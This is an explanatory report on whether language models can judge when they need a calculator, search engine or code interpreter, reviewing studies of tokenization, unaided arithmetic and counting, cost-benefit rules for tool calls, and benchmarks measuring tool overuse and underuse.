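# Whether language models can tell when they need a tool or a program, and what this shows about self-knowledge

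## What a language model does directly and what a tool adds

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, software picks one, and the cycle repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers also connect these models to outside programs, so that a model can send a sum to a calculator, search the web, or write a short program and receive its output. The model can then answer a question from its own processing or hand part of the work to a tool.

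A model needs some information about its own abilities to choose well when to use a tool. Calling a calculator to add 2 and 3 wastes time and money, but multiplying long numbers unaided may produce a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. Tool choice is therefore a possible test of self-knowledge, because it shows whether a model's behaviour tracks its abilities. Interpreting the test requires knowing what models do without tools and why some very simple tasks give them trouble.

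One line of code in the programming language Python can count the r's in "strawberry" or multiply 483,917 by 652,408. `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3, and `483917 * 652408` returns 315711322136. A model that answers without help relies on *direct processing*, which here means everything a model does without outside execution or lookup, including any reasoning it writes out.

### Tokens and the letters inside them

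A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens (whole words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that most current models use byte-pair encoding, which builds this vocabulary from the chunks that appear most often in a body of text. Ordinary words therefore need fewer tokens than unusual strings of the same length. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of character-level tests, measured about 3.2 characters per token in English and 1.9 in random strings.

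The word "strawberry" may reach the network as three numbers, standing for the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" (the split differs between models). The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. A model could still count letters in principle. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that the number of times a letter appears in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could memorise the counts for every token and add them up, but it would have to use those counts at the right moment.

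Many older open models failed at this. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave one fixed answer, typically 1. Leading models now get "strawberry" right. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collects screenshots from November 2025 in which the best chatbots of that time still got misspelled and invented words wrong, along with evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. The screenshots are a few selected examples from models that are now a year old, but they show why a famous question is a poor test, since a model may answer it correctly by recalling a fact about one word.

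The model can also get around the problem by writing the word out letter by letter, which makes each letter a separate token, and then counting the letters. Even small models can often do this when a user tells them to, but they answer immediately when nobody does.

### One pass, or many written steps

A language model produces each new token with a *forward pass*, a single run of the network from the input tokens through a fixed stack of layers to the probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is the same for 2 + 2 as for the product of two six-digit numbers, which limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out in one pass. Schoolbook multiplication of two six-digit numbers takes 36 single-digit products, plus carries and additions that depend on one another. A model that must answer immediately also has to produce the leading digits first, although these depend on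 carries from the digits to their right.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, loosens this limit. Generating *m* tokens takes *m* forward passes, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out, and the text carries intermediate results from one pass to the next. For example, the model can write down a partial product and use it in later passes. Many questions don't need written reasoning. On two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, the models in that paper still scored between 68% and 95% with answers capped at 32 tokens. Longer calculations can benefit from being split into steps. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), models solved 72.9% of arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators when they had to return the answer in a single request, and 83.4% when software called the model repeatedly, one step at a time, and kept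 the intermediate results in a memory.

### Why long procedures fail

Each extra step on scratch paper is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets a hundred steps right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. The chance of getting every step right falls to one half at *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy on short tasks produce large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

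*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a system in which a small model does pencil-and-paper arithmetic one column at a time. The system took 96 elementary steps to multiply 123,456 by 654,321. A model with 99% accuracy per step would get that product right 38% of the time.

The independence assumption holds fairly well for one kind of error. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Many mistakes occurred at what they call close carries, columns that sum to 9 or 10, where the model carried on a 9 or failed to carry on a 10. For problems with exactly 15 close carries, about 75 digits long, the researchers counted how many the model got right before its first carry error. The results were often near what independent errors would produce, though several models made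 fewer errors than predicted on the last close carry.

Their other main error has more to do with tokens. Models often added the numbers as if one were shifted a few places to the left or right. GPT-5, whose errors were mostly of this kind, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so at any other length the last token has only one or two digits.

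In longer tasks, errors at different steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, with no written reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, so errors made later errors more likely. Models that reason in writing before each answer did not show this effect. The formula therefore overestimates the success rate of a model that builds on its own mistakes and underestimates that of a model that goes back and corrects them.

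### What current models compute unaided

Most of those figures come from models that newer ones have replaced. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten models the same sums and products, with 20 problems at each length and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The described setup included no tools. The table shows how many of the 20 answers were exact for eight of the models. All used written reasoning except the smallest, which did better without it.

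| Model | 6-digit products | 20-digit products | 100-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

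The six-digit product, a standard example of what language models cannot do, is now routine for strong models. If columns failed independently, 19 correct sums out of 20 at 1,000 digits would mean an error in roughly one column in 20,000. (Each model had one try per problem, so gaps of a few problems mean little.)

A model's *capability boundary* separates the tasks it solves reliably by direct processing from those it does not. The table shows how much this boundary varies between models, so whether a task needs a tool depends on the model. For example, Qwen3.5-0.8B needs a calculator to compute a six-digit product, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not.

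The remaining errors are hard to spot because every wrong sum from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 was a finished answer, well within the token budget and in the same form as the correct ones. The number of wrong digits ranged from one to hundreds.

### Counting identical items

Language models have become much better at arithmetic but not at counting. In May 2026 two Stanford engineers, Dai and Fan, proposed a measure called Stable Counting Capacity in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. The model is shown a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and has to say how many there are with tools switched off. The task needs no knowledge, and the way the tokenizer splits the text doesn't change the count. The test started with 16 rows whose lengths were chosen at random within 20% of a central length of 32. If the average error stayed below 5% of the central length,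 the test moved on to longer rows. Otherwise it narrowed in on the length at which the model began to fail.

Dai and Fan's revised paper, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), tested 205 models, up from 126 model variants in the earlier version. It also defined counting capacity more strictly, as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Across release years, the median grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold.

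Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few isolated slips, and then failed within a narrow band. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the counting capacity. Independent slips could not cause so sharp a drop. If each item had the same independent chance *p* of being counted correctly, accuracy on *n* items would be *pⁿ*, and the length would have to increase sevenfold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. Past the boundary, many wrong answers were round numbers or were off by exactly 100.

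Written reasoning did not improve the median result either. Across 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, at 224 times the output tokens, though some models gained or lost a good deal. According to Dai and Fan, written notes help only when they can be tied to a place in the text, so a note such as "forty so far" is useless if the fortieth *a* looks like every other.

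The counting task is artificial, and the results depend on how the items are separated. One model counted to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Dai and Fan do not claim to have shown that counting matters for practical work. Still, the best model in their study failed beyond 627 items, whereas four of the models that Mohsenvand tested got every 20-digit product right. Together, these results suggest that how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it directly.

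### How a tool call works

A program can easily count a million identical letters, but a model needs surrounding software to run one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this software the harness. The harness describes each available tool in the prompt, giving its name, what it does and what input it takes. The model generates text as usual. If that text contains a *tool call* (structured output in the agreed format), the harness pauses generation, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads. Generation then resumes. For the product above, the model would write `print(483917 * 652408)` inside a call to a Python tool, and the digits 315711322136 would appear in its context, ready to copy. A tool call in which the model writes a program and receives its output is called *code execution*.

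When a model uses a tool to multiply, the tool does the arithmetic, but the model still decides whether to call it, writes the call and reads the result. The model does these things by ordinary token prediction and can make its usual mistakes in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was by far the most accurate system that Bie and colleagues tested, but it still made errors, either because it did not use the tool or because it miscopied the tool's answer. A version of Mohsenvand's model trained for conversation turned about 7% of word problems into the wrong calculation. Similar errors can affect counting. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call, both began to miscopy it after a few hundred items. A counting program would then count the miscopied row, unless the harness passed it the original text directly.

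### Monitoring and regulation

The judgement that should come before a tool call is a form of what psychologists call *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. An influential model by Nelson and Narens (1990) divides metacognition into monitoring, which means judging how the thinking is going or will go, and control, or regulation, which means changing course based on that judgement. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan et al., 2025) gives the example of a person who notices that a word on the tip of the tongue will not come (monitoring), then gives up the search and paraphrases instead (regulation). A language model would do the equivalent if it registered that a direct answer would probably fail and called a tool for that reason.

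This gives three separate questions: whether the model can do the task directly, whether it can tell if it can, and whether it acts on that judgement. A good score on one is weak evidence about the others. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved none of the 20 six-digit products, yet with four worked examples in its prompt, it called for exact computation in 81% of the test problems that required it. That is sensible behaviour, but the examples had shown the model when to call, so it could have done this without recognising any weakness of its own. An instruction to use the calculator for all arithmetic would have a similar effect.

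When the strongest models confidently give a wrong sum, the network may have had no internal signal that the answer was doubtful, or it may have had one that didn't affect the reply. Both cases produce the same text, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

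## When a tool is needed, and how often models judge it rightly

To judge whether a model was right to call a tool, researchers have to know whether it needed one. A model needs a tool to report today's weather, because it can't have learned that in training. Whether it needs one to compute 867 × 671 depends on the model. *Tool necessity* is whether a task lies beyond the model's capability boundary. *Tool overuse* is calling a tool for a task the model would reliably solve directly, and *tool underuse* is answering directly when the model needs a tool to be reliable. Claims about either depend on how accurately the researchers' test locates the boundary.

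### One label for all models, or one for each

In most earlier work, a person or a strong language model read each question and gave it a fixed label for whether it needed a tool. Fixed labels work well for extreme cases, such as fetching a weather report or paraphrasing a paragraph, but poorly for six-digit multiplication, because some models need a calculator for it and others don't.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested each model instead of relying on a judge's opinion. They gave the model every task 10 times without tools, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that its answers could differ between runs. If all ten answers were correct, the task counted as tool-unnecessary for that model; otherwise, it counted as tool-necessary.

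This test is strict because it labels a tool "unnecessary" for a task only if the model gets all ten runs right, and "necessary" otherwise. The labels are noisy near the boundary. A model that solves a task 95% of the time gets all ten runs right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so two repetitions of the test would disagree about the label 48% of the time. Labels are more consistent further from the boundary. A model that is right 99% of the time passes with probability 0.90, and one that is right 80% of the time with probability 0.11.

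Adding runs mostly shifts the noise to tasks that the model solves more reliably. With five runs, a task that the model solves 87% of the time is equally likely to be labelled tool-necessary or not. That point rises to 93% with ten runs and 95.5% with fifteen. *N* therefore sets how reliable a model must be for a tool to count as unnecessary, and a very large *N* would leave only the tasks that the model never gets wrong in that category. In Cheng and colleagues' own check, the average share of arithmetic problems labelled tool-necessary rose from 26.2% at five runs to 32.0% at ten and 34.7% at fifteen. For factual questions, it rose from 22.5% to 28.2% and 31.4%.

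This noise affects comparisons between the labels and a model's behaviour. A model with perfect knowledge of its own reliability might sensibly answer directly on every task it gets right 95% of the time, and the test would count four in ten of those answers as underuse. But noise of this size can't explain the largest mismatches below. For Qwen3-8B, going from five runs to fifteen raised the tool-necessary share of arithmetic problems by only 6 percentage points, while its tool use disagreed with the labels on 41.7% of problems.

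### Weighing the gain against the cost

The ten-run test shows only whether a model can do without a tool. A sensible decision also depends on how well the model does with the tool, what the call costs and how much a wrong answer matters. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers correctly by itself, *q* the chance that it does so with the tool, *V* the value of a correct answer and *c* the extra cost of the call. A call pays for itself if

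(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *c*,

which is the same as saying that *p* is below *q* − *c*/*V*.

If a correct answer is worth a dollar, a calculator call costs one cent, and the model gets 99% of answers right with the calculator because it occasionally miscopies a number, the break-even point is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A model that is right 95% of the time by itself should use the calculator, since a hundred calls cost one dollar and yield about four more correct answers, while a model that is right 99% of the time should answer directly. If the tool is instead a web search that costs five cents and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, the break-even point falls to 0.85, and the model that is right 95% of the time would spend money to get fewer answers right.

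By this rule, some "overuse" is reasonable caution. The ten-run test labels the calculator "unnecessary" for the 95% task 60% of the time, and then counts calling it as a mistake, even though the call brings in four cents on average and costs one.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for caution. A model might get two sorts of problem in equal numbers and be unable to tell them apart. If it always solves one sort and solves the other 90% of the time, its average is 95%, so calling the calculator on everything beats calling it on nothing. Half of those calls are needless by any definition, but the model can't tell which half. A high rate of needless calls can therefore come from poor self-knowledge combined with a good decision rule.

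Direct processing also uses compute. If a model needs thousands of tokens of written reasoning to multiply numbers correctly, a one-line program may use less, in which case *c* is negative and the call can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran seven models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.5, on each task without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with a free choice of whether to call it. They define the utility of a call as the score with a compulsory call minus the score without the tool. A model that scores 0.9 out of 1 without the tool can gain at most 0.1, and utility is negative when the call lowers the score.

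One of their tasks asked for descriptions of 500 entities taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool and a language model checking the facts. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B had a low or middling score on 350 of them, and search improved 154 of those (44%). It scored high on the other 150, and search made 48 of those worse (32%). Part of that harm is probably luck, because descriptions picked for a high first score will tend to score lower on any second attempt. But search results also introduce errors, and the direction of the result fits the rule that calls help most where the model is weak.

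But a tool call isn't always worthwhile, even when a model does badly without the tool. On word problems with large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.14 when Wu and colleagues let it use the calculator on only 20% of the problems, and 0.02 when it chose freely and used it on 97%. It clearly needed help with the arithmetic, but it used the calculator so badly that the extra calls lowered its score. If we judged need only from runs without the tool, nearly all of these problems would count as needing it, yet most of the calls would still not be worth making under the cost rule.

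On average, searching made almost no difference to how well GPT-5.5 described entities. It scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search, and 0.85 when it decided for itself, which led it to search 32% of the time. Choosing the better of the two results for each entity would have given 0.94, with searches on 39% of them. Wu and colleagues take the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 as a sign of poor decisions, and they found both wasted and missed calls. However, no decision-maker could close the whole gap, because picking the better of two variable results after the fact raises the score even when the tool adds nothing. For example, two independent tries at a yes-or-no task, each right 85% of the time, include at least one right answer 98% of the time. Wu and colleagues do call 0.94 a hindsight upper bound. They also limited each answer to 512 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning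 and probably made some tasks seem to need a tool more than they do.

### Calling only when the model cannot do without

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend a stricter principle. They define an agent as a model that combines its own reasoning with outside tools, and argue that it should call a tool only when this is "epistemically necessary", meaning that it cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. The tasks a model can do reliably this way form its internal task set. The edge of that set is its knowledge boundary, which corresponds to the capability boundary in this report. They stress that this boundary differs between models. Since a model can't observe its own boundary, it has to estimate its chance of success and call a tool if the estimate falls below a threshold *α*.

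This looks like the cost rule with *α* in place of *q* − *c*/*V*. Wang and colleagues let agents use different thresholds to suit their tolerance for risk or the conditions they work in, but deny that saving money or time justifies the rule. Because *α* doesn't depend on how well the model uses the tool, applying the principle would not reveal a problem like the one Llama-3.2-3B has with its calculator.

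One of their two reasons rests on a quantity called epistemic effort, the amount of uncertainty that must be resolved to complete a task. They argue that every task has a minimum amount, so a tool can only shift effort from inside the model to outside it. By definition, no successful strategy goes below the minimum, but that doesn't make shifting the effort pointless. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes a processor a tiny fraction of the work it takes a language model. A measure that treats the two as equal leaves out this saving, which is the main reason to use a calculator.

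The other reason, Wang and colleagues argue, is that an agent gets no practice at tasks it could have solved but hands over, so its own reasoning stops improving. This could well be true during training, where practice changes the network. It has much less force for a finished model, whose weights stay the same however many sums it works out, and Wang and colleagues describe a model's internal ability as relatively stable after pretraining. The argument therefore gives a developer a reason to discourage needless calls during training, but it gives no such reason to a person who wants a correct invoice. Even in training, someone would have to show that arithmetic without a tool is a skill worth the effort, or that practice at it improves reasoning elsewhere.

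The two rules lead to different judgements of the same behaviour. A model that sends every two-digit sum to a free and reliable calculator breaks the epistemic rule with each call but loses almost nothing under the cost rule. Anyone who counts such calls as failures of judgement is in effect siding with Wang and colleagues, usually without saying so.

### Four small models with a calculator and a search engine

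Cheng and colleagues compared their labels with what four open models did when they had a tool, which was a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for factual questions. The 4,000 arithmetic problems ranged from single sums like 21 + 59, through products of two three-digit numbers, to chains of up to 39 one-digit numbers to add and subtract. The factual questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

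The models' calls disagreed with the labels on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. These totals combine needless calls and missed calls. It is more useful to compare how often a model called the tool when it needed it with how often it called when it did not. Qwen3-8B, for example, called the calculator on 438 of the 578 problems where it needed it (76%) and on 1,526 of the 3,422 where it did not (45%).

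| Model | Calculator calls when needed | Calculator calls when not needed | Arithmetic mismatch | Searches when needed | Searches when not needed | TruthfulQA mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

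If a model's tool calls track its abilities, it should call a tool more often when it needs one. Models did so in seven of the eight comparisons, by 6 to 31 percentage points. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, which called the calculator on 25% of the arithmetic problems where it needed help and 31% of those where it did not. Tool use was therefore usually related to need, but only weakly.

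The mismatch rate hides much of this and is a poor guide to judgement. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B has the second-highest mismatch, yet its calls track its needs better than any other model's, with a gap of 31 points. Qwen3-4B has the lowest, largely because it seldom needs the calculator and seldom calls it. A model that never called a tool would have a mismatch equal to its share of tasks that need one, and this would be lower than the real model's mismatch in seven of the eight cases. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, whose mismatch is 38.5% but would be 40.6% if it never called the calculator.

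It also gives the two kinds of error the same weight, though their consequences differ. Qwen3-8B made 1,526 needless calculator calls, which wasted only a little computing time because a calculator takes little compute to run. Llama-3.2-3B missed 1,559 useful calls, so it gave direct answers to problems that it had got wrong at least once in ten tries.

The results for search are harder to interpret. The label shows only that a model sometimes gets a TruthfulQA question wrong without help, not whether a search would fix the answer. Many of these questions are about common misconceptions, and a search engine can return the same misconception. Some of the searches that models failed to make may therefore not have been worth making under the cost rule.

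All four models are small and now old. The strongest models in Mohsenvand's test could presumably do nearly all of this arithmetic without a tool, so testing their judgement would require much longer numbers.

### Overuse as the default

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark built around three questions that a model would have to answer about itself. The first is whether it can do a calculation. A model can add 20 and 20 but probably can't compute the determinant of a five-by-five matrix. The second is whether it knows a fact, such as the year of the Moon landing. The third is whether it can carry out a long procedure without making a mistake, such as tracing a program through twenty rounds of a loop.

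Each question has six simulated environments, 18 in all, each with its own tools. Fifteen contain single tasks, and three contain chains of tasks in which each result is used in the next step. The test set has 2,700 tasks, in easy, medium and hard versions. Sun and colleagues invented the facts in the hard knowledge tasks so that models couldn't answer from memory. One task is to give the year of the Accord of Velmorath, which exists only in the benchmark's database. Another is to give the output of a hash function (a procedure that scrambles text into a code) with non-standard constants, whereas the easy version is to give the well-known MD5 hash of the word "hello".

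Sun and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Llama models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. With no instruction for or against tools, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single tasks. On the 750 easy ones, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. The paper concludes that models overuse tools by default. (These are totals of calls and not of tasks with a call. A model can call several times on one task, and the document-search environment takes two calls by design.)

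Data in the same paper show that this conclusion needs correcting. When Sun and colleagues took the tools away to check the difficulty levels, the six models solved only 69.4% of the easy tasks on average. Qwen3-32B solved 82.8%, but Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, solved 37.0%. Since the smallest model could not solve most of the "easy" tasks without tools, calling a tool on nearly every one was close to the right policy.

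When Sun and colleagues told the models not to use tools, calls on easy tasks fell by an average of 0.72 per task, and accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points. That is a loss of about 25 points for each call given up, compared with about 60 on hard tasks. By the cost rule, the average call on an easy task was worth making unless it cost more than a quarter of the value of a correct answer. These averages mix very useful calls with useless ones, so the models, especially the larger ones, may still overuse tools considerably. But the averages do show that the number of calls on easy tasks is a bad measure of overuse.

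Sun and colleagues also labelled tasks separately for each model, based on a single attempt without tools, but they used these labels to train a classifier on the models' internal activations.

### What models list and what they use

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) test newer and stronger models in *From Knowing to Acting*. Their evaluation method, KAPRO, gives a model two requests about the same task. In one, the model must list the tools it needs without starting work, which they call knowing. In the other, the model does the task and they record the tools it uses, which they call acting.

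The tasks come from the paper's dataset, KAware, which has 1,076 tasks. In 310 of them, every part requires an outside tool. Another 398 are internal tasks, such as translation or summarising, and are labelled as needing no tool. The other 368 mix the two, as in a question about the capital of France and the weather there today.

Li and colleagues used fixed labels based on the tools rather than the models. They had a language model check each tool's description against six criteria: whether the tool changes something in the world, fetches live data, accesses private data, handles more data than a model can read, does complex computation, or works with a medium the model can't process, such as audio. A tool that met any criterion counted as external. Three people relabelled 400 tools using the same criteria, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 90% of them.

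The score for each task is the Jaccard similarity between the tools that a model listed or used, *X*, and the tools that the label requires, *T*:

*J*(*X*, *T*) = |*X* ∩ *T*| / |*X* ∪ *T*|.

This score is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a task requires only the weather tool and the model uses both that and a search engine, it scores 1/2. If both sets are empty, the score is 1. On an internal task the required set is always empty, so any tool call gives a score of 0, and the average acting score is the percentage of tasks on which the model used no tool.

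The table gives results for six of the 18 models, in percent. The last column is the share of internal tasks that each model completed correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Model | External: knowing | External: acting | Internal: knowing | Internal: acting | Internal: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 81 | 94 | 59 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 33 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 86 | 37 | 41 | 59 |
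| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 98 | 96 | 45 | 14 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99 | 97 | 33 | 17 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 84 | 24 | 46 | 59 |

All the models did well at listing tools for external tasks, which required them. But a model that always listed the obvious tools would also do well on these tasks, and GPT-4o behaved rather like that, scoring 99% on external tasks and 24% on internal ones, which required no tools. Only the internal tasks test whether a model refrains from listing or using tools it doesn't need. On those tasks, GPT-5 correctly listed no tool 94% of the time but used none only 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 listed none 68% of the time and used none 33% of the time, and on 45% of the internal tasks it listed no tool when asked and then used one anyway.

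Li and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the scores for knowing and acting, and describe it as a measure of self-awareness. GPT-5 has the highest average, ahead of GPT-5.5, but its lead may come partly from how they built the dataset. They had GPT-5 try each candidate task and kept only the tasks where its pattern of tool use matched the label. They acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 may have biased the results for those two models.

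The pass rates cast doubt on whether the internal tasks really needed no tools. If no tools were needed, calling them shouldn't have helped, yet the models that passed the most internal tasks were generally the ones that called tools most often. Seven of the 18 models passed fewer than 61% of the internal tasks, and they made no tool calls on 32% to 59% of the internal tasks. The other eleven passed more than 83% and made no calls on only 14% to 45%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the calls helped. But GPT-5.5 made no calls on 33% of internal tasks, against 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and passed fewer internal tasks overall, so its restraint wasn't clearly the better judgement.

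Fixed labels can't show whether a model judged its need for a tool correctly, because they are the same for GPT-4o as for GPT-5.5. KAPRO scores a call to a translation tool as zero, even when the model would have mistranslated the text without it. The call is good judgement in that case, and overuse only if the model could have translated the text correctly by itself. Telling these cases apart requires running each model on each task without tools, as Cheng and colleagues did. Li and colleagues expect the opposite error to appear over time, as newer models learn to do unaided the tasks that the dataset now marks as needing a tool.

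KAPRO does capture inconsistency without relying on the labels. A model that lists no tool for a task and then uses one is inconsistent, whether or not it could have done the task without the tool. Even so, it may not have misjudged its need, since it might have used the tool only to check its answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Sun and colleagues found overuse nearly everywhere, while Cheng and colleagues found that three of their four models mostly underused the calculator. The same model can overuse a tool in one study and underuse it in another. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 28% of Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems and on 97% of Wu and colleagues' word problems. It used search on 20% of the TruthfulQA questions and on 100% of the entities. The questions differ, but the set-up probably explains more of the jump from 20% to 100% than the questions do. In Wu and colleagues'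 experiments, the model first decided, in a separate step, whether to call the tool, and then wrote its answer.

*Agentic scaffolding*, the tool descriptions and standing instructions that surround a user's request, appears to make models more likely to call tools. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traced the decision inside models and found that the scaffold creates a tendency to call, which the content of the request then suppresses if no tool is necessary. On this account, a model overuses tools when this suppression fails, and the strength of its initial tendency to call depends on how researchers write the scaffold.

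Models also differ a good deal. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Some were control tasks, which came with the same tools but which a model should answer directly. Most models didn't call the tools on the control tasks, but the Llama-3.1 models called them every time. On these tasks, Llama-3.1-70B and the similarly large Qwen2.5-72B differed in accuracy by 89 percentage points. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator on only 19% of the problems, so it isn't safe to generalise that Llama models overuse tools or that they underuse them.

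The mix of tasks also affects how much overuse and underuse a study finds. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only 14% of its problems, so its underuse could never exceed 14% of the total, while its overuse could reach 86%. For Llama-3.2-3B, which needed help on 52%, the limits were about even. A benchmark filled with easy problems will show mostly overuse, and one filled with hard problems mostly underuse, even if the models' judgement is equally good on both. Researchers can avoid this by computing separate call rates for problems where the tool is needed and problems where it isn't.

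Having a tool available can also make models fail questions they could otherwise answer. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which atmospheric layer contains most weather, with and without a related tool that could not help, such as a lookup for current weather. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but with the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS-20B and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed.

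Flash-Lite would score almost perfectly on a count of needless calls. The result is also a problem for the ten-run test and for Wu and colleagues' measure of need. Both measure what a model can do directly by taking its tools away, but for some models, just having a tool available changes what they can do directly.

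## Choosing between a program and written reasoning

A calculator or a weather service does one job, so a model can more or less work out from its description when to use it. The description of a code interpreter helps much less with this decision, because the interpreter runs whatever program the model writes and can be used to count letters, plan a route or test every arrangement of a puzzle. To use code well, a model has to recognize that a question in ordinary words can be answered with an algorithm, write that algorithm, and rely on the program's output over its own first guess.

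In the puzzle Game 24, the player gets four numbers, such as 1, 3, 4 and 6, and must combine them with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. A model reasoning in writing tries one combination after another, much as a person would, while a program can try them all. There are 24 ways to order four numbers, 64 ways to choose the three operators between them, and five ways to place the brackets, so the full search covers 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions. A computer can check these in well under a second and find the solution 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4).

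### Small numbers, large numbers and those in between

In 2024 the best-known system of this kind was OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which let GPT models write and run Python. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 14 tasks, including multiplication, Game 24 and robot planning. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and three had Code Interpreter.

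When GPT-4o could choose between text and code, it multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, and got both right. Its mistakes were on numbers in between, which it often multiplied incorrectly in text. It scored 84% on the multiplication problems overall. It wrote code for 77% of them and got all of those right, but it answered the other 23% in text and got more than two thirds of those wrong.

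Chen and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a misplaced threshold explains only part of the problem. When they told GPT-4o to answer in text, it solved 38% of the problems. When it could choose, it answered only 23% in text, so it used code on at least 15% of the problems even though it had solved them in text. It answered another 16% in text and got them wrong. These are single attempts, so some of the overlap is luck. Still, GPT-4o seems to have both overused and underused code on the same task, which suggests that its choice tracked the size of the numbers in a problem more closely than its own ability to solve it.

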